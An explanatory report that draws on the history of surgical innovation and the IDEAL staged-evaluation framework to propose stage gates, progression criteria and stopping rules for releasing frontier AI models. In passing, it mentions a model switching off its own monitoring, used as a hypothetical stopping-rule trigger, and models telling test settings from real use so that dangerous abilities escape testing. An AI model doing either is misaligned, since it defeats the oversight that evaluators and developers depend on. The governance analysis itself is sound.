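# The staged introduction of new surgery as a template for releasing frontier AI models

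## What do a new operation and a new AI model have in common?

The IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment, Long-term study) sets out stages for introducing and evaluating new surgical operations, from the first patient to the monitoring of an operation that most surgeons in a field already perform. It grew out of meetings of surgeons and research methodologists at Balliol College, Oxford, in 2007 and 2008, according to the IDEAL Collaboration, which now promotes it. One of the founding papers, *Evaluation and stages of surgical innovations* (Barkun, Aronson and colleagues, 2009), argued that surgeons should take up new operations on evidence rather than by trial and error, and called some form of regulation desirable.

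A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build these models also release them in stages, usually to their own staff first, sometimes to chosen customers next, and then to the public. Each company largely decides its own stages. Whether surgery's pathway could serve as a template depends on how similar the two cases are.

### Drugs, devices and operations

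*Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation* (Roberts, Zygun and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the fixed sequence that a new medicine goes through in the United States and Canada with the much looser path of a new operation. The manufacturer tests the compound in animals, then applies for permission to try it in people. Human studies follow in three phases, first in a small group of healthy volunteers, then in patients with the disease, and finally in hundreds or thousands of patients in randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration or Health Canada can approve the drug for sale only after all three phases. Development therefore comes before adoption, and pharmacists dispense the same compound that the trials tested.

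Medical devices have regulators too, and in Britain the regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. *Understanding stage of innovation of invasive procedures and devices* (Scroggie, Elliott and colleagues, 2022) explains that an approved body may have to examine a device's scientific data, manufacturing and quality management before it issues a certificate.

A new operation that uses existing instruments has usually needed no outside permission. Roberts and colleagues report that no formal framework covers such operations in North America unless the surgeons present their work as research, which requires review by an ethics board, or use a drug or device that falls under the regulator. The Belmont Report of 1979, a US commission's document on research ethics, called for formal study of "radically new" procedures, but the phrase remains ill-defined. In Britain, the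 National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance to the health service, recommends that hospitals review, authorise and monitor new procedures, and the Royal College of Surgeons of England favours using local committees to do this. Scroggie and colleagues point out that neither recommendation has legal force. It is also often hard to tell when the recommendations apply, because surgeons vary their technique all the time and no clear line separates variation from innovation.

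Damage control laparotomy spread widely this way. A surgeon opens the abdomen of a badly injured patient, does only what is urgent, closes it temporarily and operates again after the patient has spent time in intensive care. Surgeons devised it because such patients often died of hypothermia, acidic blood and failed clotting when surgeons tried to repair everything in one long operation. It changed trauma care with less evidence than a drug would have needed to go on sale. According to Roberts and colleagues, there was very little evidence comparing it with the single long operation.

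Roberts and colleagues argue that the way drugs are evaluated cannot work for operations, because surgeons keep developing an operation well after they adopt it. A randomised trial that starts too early locks in a technique that is still improving, and partly measures the surgeons' inexperience with it. If the trial starts too late, surgeons will have made up their minds and won't assign patients to the old or new operation at random. They will have lost what trialists call equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. IDEAL is an attempt to evaluate operations in a way that allows for how they differ from drugs.

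### What a frontier model is, and who gets to use it

A general-purpose model learns patterns from very large amounts of data instead of following hand-written rules, and can then do many kinds of work, from writing text and code to operating a computer. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A developer can change the system considerably without changing the weights.

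A new AI model is first used inside the company that built it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models as those that laboratories use for privileged tasks, such as AI research. This stage lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4 spent roughly six months in it. Internal deployment looks more like a new operation's first patients than like the animal laboratory, because the models do real work, often with access to the company's code, training infrastructure and security controls. Outsiders see very little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the public therefore can't pressure companies to fix problems at this stage, as it often does with released products.

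A limited release gives access only to selected outside users. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave a small set of cybersecurity partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. With general access, the model usually runs on machines the developer controls, and anyone who signs up can send it requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for misuse, change the safeguards for everyone at once, or cut off a user.

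A developer loses all of that when it publishes the weights for download, the only form of release it cannot reverse. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy still has a working model. Users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and no one can make them install a corrected version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can still open a closed model later, but cannot undo that decision. Openness does have real benefits, including independent research and use by people who cannot send their data to a foreign server.

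"Staged release" has meant different things. In 2019 OpenAI used the term for publishing the weights of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, weaker versions first. The term has since become vaguer, according to *staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for releasing a model to progressively larger groups. This sense is the closest to how new surgery is introduced, provided that somebody decides whether to proceed before each new group, instead of just following a schedule.

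Legally, frontier models fall between operations and drugs, probably nearer to operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. That is more than the law requires of a surgeon with a new technique. But Delaney and colleagues note that neither act sets a minimum standard for the plan, so developers still set the conditions their own models have to meet.

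### Where the likeness lies

Surgeons change an operation while they are learning to do it. In the early part of IDEAL's second stage, a few surgeons outside the original hospital perform it on small groups of patients while its technical details are still changing. Developers also change models that are already in use. They train them further, connect them to new sources of information and adjust the software around them in response to what users run into. A test result is therefore evidence about the version tested, and how far it applies to later versions is a matter of judgment.

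The results of an operation or a model also depend on who uses it and where. An operation's outcome depends on the surgeon's decisions and technical skill, the anaesthetist, the nurses and the care that follows. Published trials often leave this out. Roberts and colleagues cite a survey of 120 surgical trials in which fewer than 40% gave any data on anaesthetic management or postoperative care. A frontier model's capabilities depend on context, prompting (how the user words the request), the tools connected to the model and the other systems it feeds into, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). That paper reviews the literature and does not measure these effects, but the point is hard to dispute, because the same weights can do far more with a web browser and a command line than in a chat window.

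Both can also fail in ways that earlier testing missed. Surgeons at first considered new vaginal mesh procedures for urinary incontinence safe and effective, and the potential for harm became apparent only after several years. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. This is the least distinctive of the three similarities, since drugs can also have rare side effects that appear only in wide use. AI also has a complication that surgery lacks. The same report finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up in testing at all.

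### Earlier borrowings from surgery

Researchers in clinical AI have already drawn part of this comparison. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), known as DECIDE-AI, sets out what a study should report when doctors first use an AI tool on real patients. It states that early evaluation of clinical AI resembles surgical innovation, because the intervention may change during the study and the characteristics of its users affect the result. Its last author, Peter McCulloch, founded the IDEAL Collaboration. The guideline has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. Experts from 18 countries, 151 in all, helped draw it up through two rounds of surveys and a final meeting, where an item needed 80% of the votes.

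The IDEAL Collaboration's *DECIDE-AI* (2022), which announces the guideline of that name, says that early clinical research in AI resembled early research in surgery, with an "anarchic mix of study designs" and much poor evidence. The paper also says that the guideline is more than IDEAL applied to AI. Doctors take time to learn when to trust a tool, and until they do, their joint performance with it fluctuates. The experts discussed adding an item on trust but left it out because there is no accepted way to measure it.

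DECIDE-AI governs only what researchers report, so a team that never studied its users' learning curve can satisfy the relevant item by saying so and explaining why. It covers tools that support a clinician's decision, not tools that replace the clinician.

*The Clinical Practice Integration of Artificial Intelligence (CPI-AI) framework* (2024) goes further by adapting the stages themselves for AI in orthopaedics. It is partly a response to problems with a sepsis-warning model built into a widely used hospital records system. When researchers tested that model on outside data, it missed a significant number of patients with sepsis and raised many false alarms.

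The framework's running example is an imagined tool that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken collarbone will fail to heal without surgery. Developers first outline the idea and build the tool on existing images, then test it on a separate set of patients. Next, the tool runs silently in the clinic, without affecting anyone's care, before doctors begin to use it. A randomised trial follows, and then permanent surveillance, because patients and X-ray machines change and the tool's accuracy may drift. Developers can also return to earlier stages. The framework is a proposal, and the paper presenting it concedes that it will make no difference to patients unless AI researchers adopt it widely.

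Both works deal with tools that have one stated purpose and an outcome that someone can check, such as whether a collarbone heals. A frontier model has no single purpose, and nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the surgical pathway to general frontier models. Extending the pathway from clinical tools to general models is therefore this report's own inference from the two literatures.

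### Gates, progression criteria and stopping rules

The orthopaedic framework uses the terms "stage gates" and "progression criteria". Here, a stage gate is a point between two stages at which a named person or body decides whether to proceed. A progression criterion is a condition, stated in advance, that the operation or model must meet before the next stage begins. A stopping rule is a result, also stated in advance, that halts or reverses the rollout.

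*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for governing medical AI tools, comes close to combining all of these. Every transition requires acceptance criteria set beforehand, named clinical and technical owners, and a rollback procedure. Once a tool is in use, preset triggers lead to responses such as suspension or retirement. A tool that succeeds at one stage still needs a separate decision to enter the next, for example to go live after running silently.

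Suppose a developer has opened a model to 200 companies and is considering general access. The progression criterion might be four weeks of use with fewer than one serious failure per 100,000 tasks. The stopping rule might be to withdraw access from all 200 companies after a single confirmed case of the model switching off its own monitoring. If the failure rate is two per 100,000, the model has missed the criterion without triggering the stopping rule, and the limited release continues.

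Advancement criteria and stopping rules also have different effects when information is missing. If nobody counts the tasks, the model cannot meet the criterion and stays at its current stage, but if nobody checks whether monitoring has been disabled, the stopping rule never triggers and access continues. A developer that has only stopping rules can therefore widen access without having checked for the problems that would trigger them.

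A stopping rule can do little once a model's weights have been downloaded, because cancelling the next version doesn't retrieve the one already released. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set more cautious capability thresholds for open releases than for closed ones. Surgery is partly similar, since a hospital can stop performing an operation as soon as a problem comes to light but cannot undo it for patients who have already had it.

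## What happened when new operations spread without staged evaluation?

Surgeons notice some kinds of harm from a new operation sooner than others. Most of the first heart transplant patients died early, so the danger was obvious. Keyhole gallbladder surgery seriously injured fewer than one patient in a hundred, and few surgeons operated often enough to see a pattern. A popular operation for angina in the 1950s seemed to help most patients, until cardiologists compared it with a fake version and found that it worked no better.

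### Heart transplantation after December 1967

Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant on 3 December 1967, at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town. Surgeons understood the operation fairly well, because Norman Shumway's group at Stanford had developed the technique in dogs, but they understood rejection much less well. In rejection, the patient's immune system attacks the new heart, and the drugs that suppress this attack also leave the patient open to infection. Barnard's team gave the first patient, Louis Washkansky, radiation and three such drugs. According to *Heart Transplant*, a review of the field, Washkansky died on the eighteenth day of pneumonia and acute rejection, so the treatment had weakened his defenses against infection without stopping the rejection.

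Other surgeons did not wait for that result. Adrian Kantrowitz transplanted a heart into a newborn baby in Brooklyn on 6 December, while Washkansky was still alive. Barnard operated on a second patient, a dentist named Philip Blaiberg, on 2 January 1968. Blaiberg was the first heart transplant patient to go home, and he lived for 19 months. *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* suggests that this success, which the press followed closely, did more than anything else to make people cautiously optimistic about the operation. Surgeons at dozens of hospitals performed roughly a hundred heart transplants in 1968, most of which failed early.

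The Cape Town team did better than most. It carried out ten transplants up to 1974, and four of the patients lived for more than 18 months. Blaiberg's autopsy also showed that severe disease had developed in the arteries of the transplanted heart, which nobody could have found in a patient who died within weeks. This disease is now the main reason that transplanted hearts fail after the first year.

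Most surgeons then stopped transplanting hearts. *Follow Your Heart* describes how Donald Ross's attempts in Britain in 1968 ended in a series of failures and a moratorium. The country had no successful heart transplant until Terence English's in July 1979. Brazilian surgeons stopped for 16 years, according to *A Pioneer of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Only four centres kept their programmes going through the 1970s, in Cape Town, Stanford, Paris and Richmond, Virginia, according to *History of Heart Transplantation*.

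The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian of science Judith Swazey called this kind of pause a "clinical moratorium". Doctors stop using an experimental treatment on patients, perhaps for weeks or years, but don't abandon it. Unlike a stopping rule, a moratorium has no trigger set in advance. In January 1968, no one had decided how many deaths would be too many or who would count them. Each hospital continued until its own surgeons, or the people around them, could no longer justify another attempt.

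The four remaining centres made progress during the pause. At Stanford, Philip Caves developed a way to take tiny samples of heart muscle from living patients, so doctors could check directly for rejection. In the early 1970s, researchers found that cyclosporine, a compound from a fungus, could suppress rejection without disabling the rest of the immune system. Stanford began giving it to heart patients in 1980, and other hospitals resumed the operation. *Cardiac Transplantation* reports that US surgeons performed 3,209 heart transplants in 2016.

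Heart-lung transplants followed a similar course. Three famous surgeons, including Barnard, each tried one between 1968 and 1971, and none of the patients survived for more than a few weeks. Bruce Reitz's group at Stanford went back to monkeys and perfected the operation on them before succeeding with its first human patient in March 1981. *Heart-lung transplantation* gives much of the credit to the "meticulous" monkey experiments. They surely helped, but Reitz also had cyclosporine, which the earlier surgeons did not, so we can't tell from this case how much the careful preparation achieved on its own.

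A staged pathway would not have produced cyclosporine any sooner, but it could have kept the transplant operation in a handful of hospitals until someone found a better way to prevent rejection. Roughly that few hospitals ended up doing the operation anyway, but only after far more had tried it.

### Keyhole gallbladder removal

Gallbladder removal was already a routine operation when Philippe Mouret, in France, first did it through small cuts with a camera and long instruments in 1987. Surgeons learned of the new method, called laparoscopic or keyhole surgery, through videos. The organisers of a 1989 surgical meeting in Louisville had left Jacques Perissat out of the main programme, so he played a videotape at a remote booth in the exhibition area. It drew a larger audience than the lectures, according to *Educational Scoring System in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Reitano, Famularo and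 colleagues, 2023). At the American College of Surgeons' congress that October, Eddie Reddick and Douglas Olsen, who had developed the operation in Nashville, showed their own videos and announced training courses, which filled very quickly, according to *Surgical societies seek control of the “laparoscopic revolution”* (Tang, 2021).

The usual course for a surgeon already in practice was two or three days of laboratory work, including practice on animals, according to Gibbs and Auerbach in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*. The surgeon would then watch or assist a colleague and do some operations under supervision before operating alone. Some surgeons evidently skipped these later steps. SAGES, an American society of keyhole and endoscopic surgeons, felt it had to state that a short course without supervised hands-on training was not an acceptable substitute, and Tang reads this as a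 sign that the problem was fairly common.

Surgeons were warned about keyhole gallbladder removal. In March 1990, an editorial in a leading surgical journal predicted that indiscriminate use of the operation would lead to more catastrophic complications and even deaths. The American College of Surgeons advised that only surgeons who could also do the open operation, through a large cut, should attempt the keyhole one. But this advice was not binding, and patients and hospitals wanted the new method. By 1993, surgeons in the United States and Canada were removing at least 80% of gallbladders this way.

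Of the possible complications, injury to the bile duct worried people most. The gallbladder empties through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct without damaging the common duct. A patient whose common duct has been cut may need complex reconstructive surgery, and on average has a worse quality of life and dies earlier.

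Pucher, Brunt and colleagues (2018), in *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, put the commonly accepted rate of bile duct injury in open gallbladder removal at 0.1–0.2%. For the keyhole operation, the largest early count comes from *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993), a survey of US hospitals that found duct injuries in 0.6% of 77,604 cases. Surgeons recognised half of these injuries only after the operation. Gibbs and Auerbach think the true rate was probably higher, because the survey relied on reports from heads of surgery departments, and only 1,750 of the 4,292 hospitals it approached replied. Schmidt, Ezer and Antal (1997), in *Bile Duct Injuries in Connection With 2500 Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies*, reported 17 injuries (0.68%) in their Hungarian series, and two of the patients died of the consequences.

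The surgeon's experience mattered a great deal. Gibbs and Auerbach cite a Belgian survey in which the injury rate was 1.3% for surgeons who had done fewer than 50 of the operations and 0.35% for more experienced surgeons. But they also cite a study with 15 injuries in more than 8,000 operations, a rate of under 0.2%, which is no worse than open surgery. Individual reports since then have ranged from 0.2% to 1.5%. At an ordinary hospital around 1990, the injury rate probably rose three- to fivefold.

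A rise of that size is hard for a single surgeon to notice. At a rate of 0.6%, a surgeon who removed 50 gallbladders a year would injure a bile duct about once every three years, and could easily attribute the injury to a difficult case.

Most of the injuries happened because surgeons misread what they saw. In keyhole surgery the surgeon works from a flat, magnified picture on a screen and never touches the tissue by hand. Pucher and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200 duct injuries, which attributed over 97% of the errors to causes other than poor technique, mainly misperception. Typically the surgeon mistook the common duct for the cystic duct and cut it. This may be why practice did not eliminate the problem. The study with 15 injuries predicted that 90% of them would fall within a surgeon's first 30 operations, but surgeons in the Belgian survey were still injuring ducts after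 more than 100 operations.

In 1995 Steven Strasberg proposed a remedy, the "critical view of safety", in which the surgeon exposes and positively identifies the structures before cutting any of them. Several large series in which surgeons routinely used the method have reported no duct injuries. But these series were retrospective and had no comparison group, and a 2011 systematic review could not show conclusively that the method lowers the injury rate.

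By then, hospitals in New York State had reported seven unusual and severe complications, and the state's Department of Health had responded by tabulating every adverse incident it knew of. Bernard and Hartman (1993), in *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, report that the department found injuries to the great vessels of the abdomen as well as more major duct injuries. They estimate that serious injuries may have been about 15 times as common as in open surgery. This estimate is far above the ratios in the hospital studies and rests on incident reports, so I would treat it as a reason for alarm and not as a measurement.

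The department then wrote to every hospital in the state about training, credentials, supervision and the monitoring of results. It reminded hospital boards that they had to decide who could perform the operation, and that the risk should be no greater than with open surgery. This limit was close to a real safety standard, because a hospital's results could be compared with those of open surgery and fall short. GFMER, a medical education foundation in Geneva, dates the guidelines to June 1992 and reports that they required surgeons to perform at least 15 procedures. It reports seven deaths, whereas Bernard and Hartman report seven complications. The guidelines arrived more than two years after the first courses, when a large share of surgeons had already switched. Gibbs and Auerbach add that training rules of this kind rested more on common sense than on rigorous evidence, and that nobody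 knows how much they influenced hospitals.

### Tying off an artery for angina

Angina is chest pain that comes on when the heart muscle gets too little blood. Two internal mammary arteries run down the inside of the chest wall, and small branches connect them to the arteries of the heart. Surgeons reasoned that tying off the mammary arteries just below those branches would send more blood to the heart. An Italian surgeon, Fieschi, first tried this in 1939. The operation needed only a small cut and a local anaesthetic.

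The operation became popular in the 1950s because of what patients said about it. *The Human Coronary Collateral Circulation, Its Extracardiac Anastomoses and Their Therapeutic Promotion* (Bigler and Seiler, 2019) describes two of the main reports. An Italian team found consistent improvement that lasted up to four years in 304 patients, and an American team found relief in 68% of 50 patients. Neither study had a control group.

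Two American teams then compared the operation with a sham, in which the surgeon cut the skin but left the arteries open. Leonard Cobb and colleagues published the first trial in 1959, with 17 patients. Hostiuc, Rentea and colleagues (2016), in *Placebo in Surgical Research*, report that five of the eight patients who had the real operation felt significantly better, as did five of the nine who had the sham. Only two patients did better on exercise tests afterwards, both in the sham group. (Bigler and Seiler give seven sham patients instead of nine, which does not fit their own total for the two trials.)

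The second trial, *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris*, came out in April 1960. Dimond, Kittle and Crockett operated on 18 patients, tying the arteries in 13 and leaving them untied in the five sham patients. Neither the patients nor the cardiologists who assessed them knew which operation each patient had had. Nine of the 13 rated themselves at least 50% better, and so did all five sham patients. One sham patient went from 15 nitroglycerin tablets a day to about one a week and wrote, "Believe I'm cured." Another felt much better six weeks after the sham operation and died suddenly the next day.

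Dimond and colleagues' second and more useful measure was the electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. They recorded 156 of these as the patients exercised. Of the 15 patients with lasting pain relief, 13 still had clearly abnormal tracings during exercise. Although these patients felt better, their hearts were apparently getting no more blood than before.

By modern standards both trials were ethically flawed, because the surgeons did not tell patients that they might get a sham operation. *The use of placebos in controlled trials of surgical interventions* (Wartolowska, Beard and Carr, 2017) traces how later researchers came to tell patients about this possibility without revealing which operation they had received. Such trials have become more common, rising from 19 in the last fifty years of the twentieth century to 66 in the first 15 years of this one.

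Bigler and Seiler dispute that the sham trials settled the matter. They argue that the trials, with 35 patients in total, were about ten times too small for an outcome as variable as angina, and that surgeons dropped the operation mainly because bypass grafting replaced it. They are right about the size, since such small trials could easily have missed a real but moderate benefit. Their point about bypass grafting is less convincing, because surgeons did not widely adopt it until the late 1960s.

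The same Swiss group has since tested a modern version, in which a cardiologist blocks the artery with a small plug. Bigler, Kieninger-Gräfitsch and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Efficacy of Permanent Internal Mammary Artery Occlusion in Chronic Coronary Syndrome*, planned to enrol 246 patients but stopped at 101 because recruitment was slow. Patients with the plug could walk on a treadmill for 23 seconds longer than before, and patients with the sham for 4 seconds longer, a difference that could easily be chance. Some secondary measures favoured the plug, including blood supply to the heart during a brief blockage, so the idea behind the old operation may have had some merit. But the 1950s trials showed that nobody could tell from patients' reports whether an operation had worked or had only left a scar. The same worry applies to AI tools whose main evidence of benefit is that users say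 they help.

### What staging would have saved, and what delay would have cost

Keyhole gallbladder removal is the hard case for anyone who wants new operations to wait, because its early supporters turned out to be right. In September 1992, a US National Institutes of Health panel concluded that the operation was safe and effective for most patients with symptomatic gallstones, as quoted in SAGES's *Guidelines for the Clinical Application of Laparoscopic Biliary Tract Surgery*. Clinical trials eventually found that it caused fewer complications overall than open surgery, and it is now the standard treatment.

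Deaths seem to have fallen too. In Maryland, 0.84% of patients died after gallbladder removal in 1989 and 0.56% in 1992, according to *Cholecystectomy Mortality Rate in Maryland Drops 33%*, The Gray Sheet's report on a study by Claudia Steiner and colleagues. But surgeons were also removing about 28% more gallbladders, often from younger patients who were less acutely ill. Adding healthier patients lowers the death rate per operation even if no patient's risk changes, so the keyhole method probably explains only part of the drop.

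Bile duct injuries also became less common, though it is not clear by how much. Pucher and colleagues found that the reported rate fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in 2010–2014, but the trend disappeared once they adjusted for differences between the studies. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) cites large studies with rates of 0.08–0.3%, which overlap with the earlier rate for open surgery. It also notes that the injuries tend to be more severe than they were when open surgery was standard.

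At a rate of 0.6%, 100,000 keyhole operations would cause roughly 600 duct injuries, compared with 100 to 200 for open surgery. The early rush therefore caused perhaps 400 to 500 extra injuries per 100,000 patients, many of them life-changing. Holding the operation back would have prevented those injuries but left 100,000 people with a large wound and a slower recovery, and reasonable people could disagree about which is worse.

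A randomised trial in 1990 would not have resolved this. It would mostly have compared experts at the old operation with beginners at the new one, the problem Roberts and colleagues describe. It would also have been far too small to detect the injuries. Pucher and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 16,989 patients in each group to show that a precaution had halved an injury rate of 0.3%.

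But supervised training offered surgeons an option between unrestricted use and a long wait for a trial. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese study of 16 surgeons who were learning the operation. Eight did ten supervised operations during training, and the other eight had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, major complications occurred in 0.5% of the first group's operations and 2% of the second's. The study was small and relied on the surgeons' own answers to questionnaires, but it suggests that supervision could have prevented much of the early harm while patients continued to get the operation.

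Supervision would have slowed the operation's spread somewhat, because in 1990 hardly anyone had enough experience to supervise. That delay seems to me the main drawback of staging in this case, and it looks modest, perhaps a year or two in some hospitals while the first surgeons trained the next.

Delaying the angina operation would have done almost no harm, and a sham-controlled trial at the start could have spared several hundred people surgery of doubtful value. The case for restricting heart transplantation is less clear. The patients of 1968 were dying and had few alternatives, so confining the operation to four or five hospitals would have denied some of them a small chance of a recovery like Blaiberg's. Most had little chance of such a recovery anyway, because the hospitals that operated on them could not yet control rejection.

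## How does surgery's staged pathway work, and is it followed?

The surgeons and methodologists who designed IDEAL adapted evaluation to surgery instead of trying to make surgery work like drug development. Their meetings at Balliol College continued until 2009, and that September *The Lancet* published three papers from them. The first described how new operations arise and spread, the second explained why they are hard to evaluate, and the third made recommendations. In the third, *No surgical innovation without evaluation*, McCulloch, Altman and colleagues (2009) reasoned that nobody could quickly change how surgeons innovate, so evaluation methods would have to fit the surgeons. Ethicon, a maker of surgical instruments, and a British public research fund helped pay for the meetings.

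Ten years later, Hirst, Philippou and colleagues (2019) published an update. They surveyed 56 experts, including surgeons, statisticians, ethicists, journal editors, purchasers of health care and people from the device industry, and settled the remaining disagreements at a meeting. The update added a preclinical stage and ethical guidance for every stage. It also advised surgeons to start registries, databases meant to record every case, as early as the first patient. The original had left registries until the end of the pathway.

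### The stages

| Stage | Question | Patients and operators | Study design | Ethical review | What must be settled before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Does the idea work physically, and what could go wrong? | No patients | Bench tests, simulators, cadavers, animals, computer models | Rules on animal research, where relevant | Every feasible study that could reveal an avoidable risk to the first patient |
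| 1. Idea | What is the new treatment, and why do patients need it? | Fewer than ten carefully chosen patients; one surgeon or a small team | Structured case report | Hospital and research ethics rules apply to a planned first use | Proof of concept, technical success, apparent safety, some promise of benefit |
| 2a. Development | Is the operation stable enough for others to copy? | Usually a few tens of patients at most; a few surgeons, normally in one hospital | Small prospective study | Research ethics review | A technique and a choice of patients stable enough for several hospitals to repeat |
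| 2b. Exploration | Have researchers dealt with the problems that could sink a randomised trial? | Often more than 100 patients; many surgeons in several hospitals | Prospective study across hospitals, or a small feasibility trial | Research ethics review, preferably with an independent oversight group | Seven endpoints, listed below |
| 3. Assessment | How does the operation compare with current treatment? | Many patients and surgeons in several hospitals | Randomised trial where feasible | Research ethics review and independent oversight | Valid evidence on relative effectiveness; a list of late and rare outcomes to watch |
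| 4. Long-term study | Are there rare or late harms, or changes in who has the operation and how well surgeons do it? | All eligible patients and surgeons | Registry | None as research, because the operation is now routine care | No further stage |

Real operations don't always follow this order. McCulloch and colleagues expected stages to overlap and surgeons to return to an earlier one when they ran into serious difficulties. Sometimes a surgeon improvises to save a patient, does the same thing for the next one, and only then realises that it is a new operation. Damage control surgery began in such emergencies. The 2009 paper therefore described research ethics approval as inappropriate for a first use, but called for the patient's full consent and, if time allowed, notice to the hospital. The 2019 update is stricter about planned first uses.

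The progression criteria in the last column contain no numbers. Neither paper gives a complication rate that an operation must stay below to advance, or a rate at which surgeons must stop. Hirst and colleagues recommend independent groups to monitor results in the later stages, and consider them highly desirable in stage 2a for risky operations, but they leave each study to decide how its group should respond to poor results. No one outside the study certifies that a stage is complete, so the surgeons developing an operation largely judge for themselves when it is ready, much as AI developers do with their models.

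### Changing the operation and reporting every change

In stage 2a, IDEAL allows surgeons to modify the operation from one patient to the next, so that they can correct flaws in their technique instead of repeating them. They must report each modification, when they made it and why. They must also report every patient's outcome, in the order the patients were operated on. McCulloch and colleagues wanted surgeons to register their plan publicly before enrolling the first patient, so that readers could compare what the surgeons intended to measure with what they published.

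One purpose of these rules is to warn other surgeons about innovations that failed. Surgeons seldom record these failures, so colleagues elsewhere repeat them on their own patients. Publishing a modification that made outcomes worse is therefore as important as publishing one that helped.

The order of the cases matters too. Suppose a surgeon joins two ends of bowel in 20 patients, and the join leaks in four of the first eight. The surgeon then changes the stitching and has no leaks in the other 12. An overall leak rate of 20% would describe neither version of the operation. A paper about the last 12 patients alone would make the operation look safe from the start. With all 20 results in order and the change marked after the eighth, a reader can see that something improved, though not whether the new stitching or the surgeon's growing experience deserves the credit. (Surgeons can follow such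 a series with a CUSUM chart, a running total that signals when failures become too frequent.)

Surgeons must also report which patients they turned down, because switching to healthier patients can improve the results by itself, as it probably did in Maryland's gallbladder figures.

Hirst and colleagues give a series of robotic oesophagectomies as a model. An oesophagectomy removes part or all of the gullet, usually because of cancer, and here the surgeons used instruments mounted on a robot. The two-surgeon team, led by Diez del Val, presented its patients in sequence from the first robotic case. For each one it reported blood loss, robotic operating time, the number of lymph nodes removed, length of hospital stay and complications. It also explained why it had rejected some patients for robotic surgery, and marked every change in technique or patient selection where it occurred in the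 sequence.

Once surgeons stop intentionally changing the operation, other hospitals can start performing it. Whether the changes have stopped is a matter of judgment, and according to the 2019 update, researchers still need better methods for deciding this.

### Getting ready for a trial

Stage 2b exists mainly because randomised trials in surgery so often fail. Surgeons disagree about which patients to include or how to do the operation, or they have already lost equipoise. The seven endpoints deal with these problems in advance. Three of them show that surgeons in general could adopt the operation:

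- agreement on what the operation consists of, including acceptable variants;
- agreement on quality standards for performing it;
- an assessment of learning curves, so that the organisers can decide which surgeons may join the trial and how to judge their results without biasing the comparison.

The other four show that a trial is feasible:

- confirmation of the right patients;
- confirmation of the right treatment to compare it with;
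- confirmation of the right primary outcome, the main result on which the trial will turn;
- evidence that surgeons and patients would accept random assignment.

A study of uterine fibroids, which are benign growths in the womb, shows how useful this preparation can be. Women in 20 hospitals chose between removal of the womb, removal of the fibroids alone, and destruction of the fibroids with focused ultrasound. Complications and early recovery differed so much between the treatments that doctors could hardly claim to be uncertain about them, so the researchers ruled both out as the main outcome of a trial. Quality of life after six months was so similar in all the groups that a trial would have needed an enormous number of women to find a difference. A trial could still answer whether the fibroids came back, and without this study researchers might have spent years on a trial of the wrong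 outcome.

Stage 2b can also lead to the conclusion that a trial is impossible or unnecessary. McCulloch and colleagues accept that nobody needed to randomise patients to learn that ether works as an anaesthetic, or that opening the windpipe helps someone whose airway is blocked. But they warn that most new operations are smaller advances, and that the surgeons who develop them tend to be too optimistic about them. Where an ordinary trial is impractical, they suggest alternatives. In an expertise-based trial, patients are randomly assigned to surgeons who each perform only the operation they prefer. In a randomised roll-out, every hospital eventually adopts the new method, but in random order, so those still waiting serve as the comparison. Public health researchers had used randomised roll-outs by 2009, but surgeons had not.

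### A trial that came late: keyhole surgery for cervical cancer

According to the 2019 update, the main trial should take place soon after the operation is stable and before surgeons use it widely. Radical hysterectomy shows what can happen otherwise. This operation treats early cervical cancer by removing the womb, the cervix and some surrounding tissue. Surgeons used to do it through a large cut in the abdomen, but many later switched to keyhole surgery, with or without a robot.

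The switch seemed well founded. *Advances in the Surgical Management of Cervical Cancer* describes earlier studies of patients' records that found similar cancer outcomes with the two methods, and a meta-analysis with the same result. By the time a trial's results came out, keyhole surgery was the standard approach in Germany and much of Europe, and many guidelines recommended it, according to *Results of a German wide survey towards current surgical approach*. In the United States, surgeons did about three quarters of radical hysterectomies this way in 2017.

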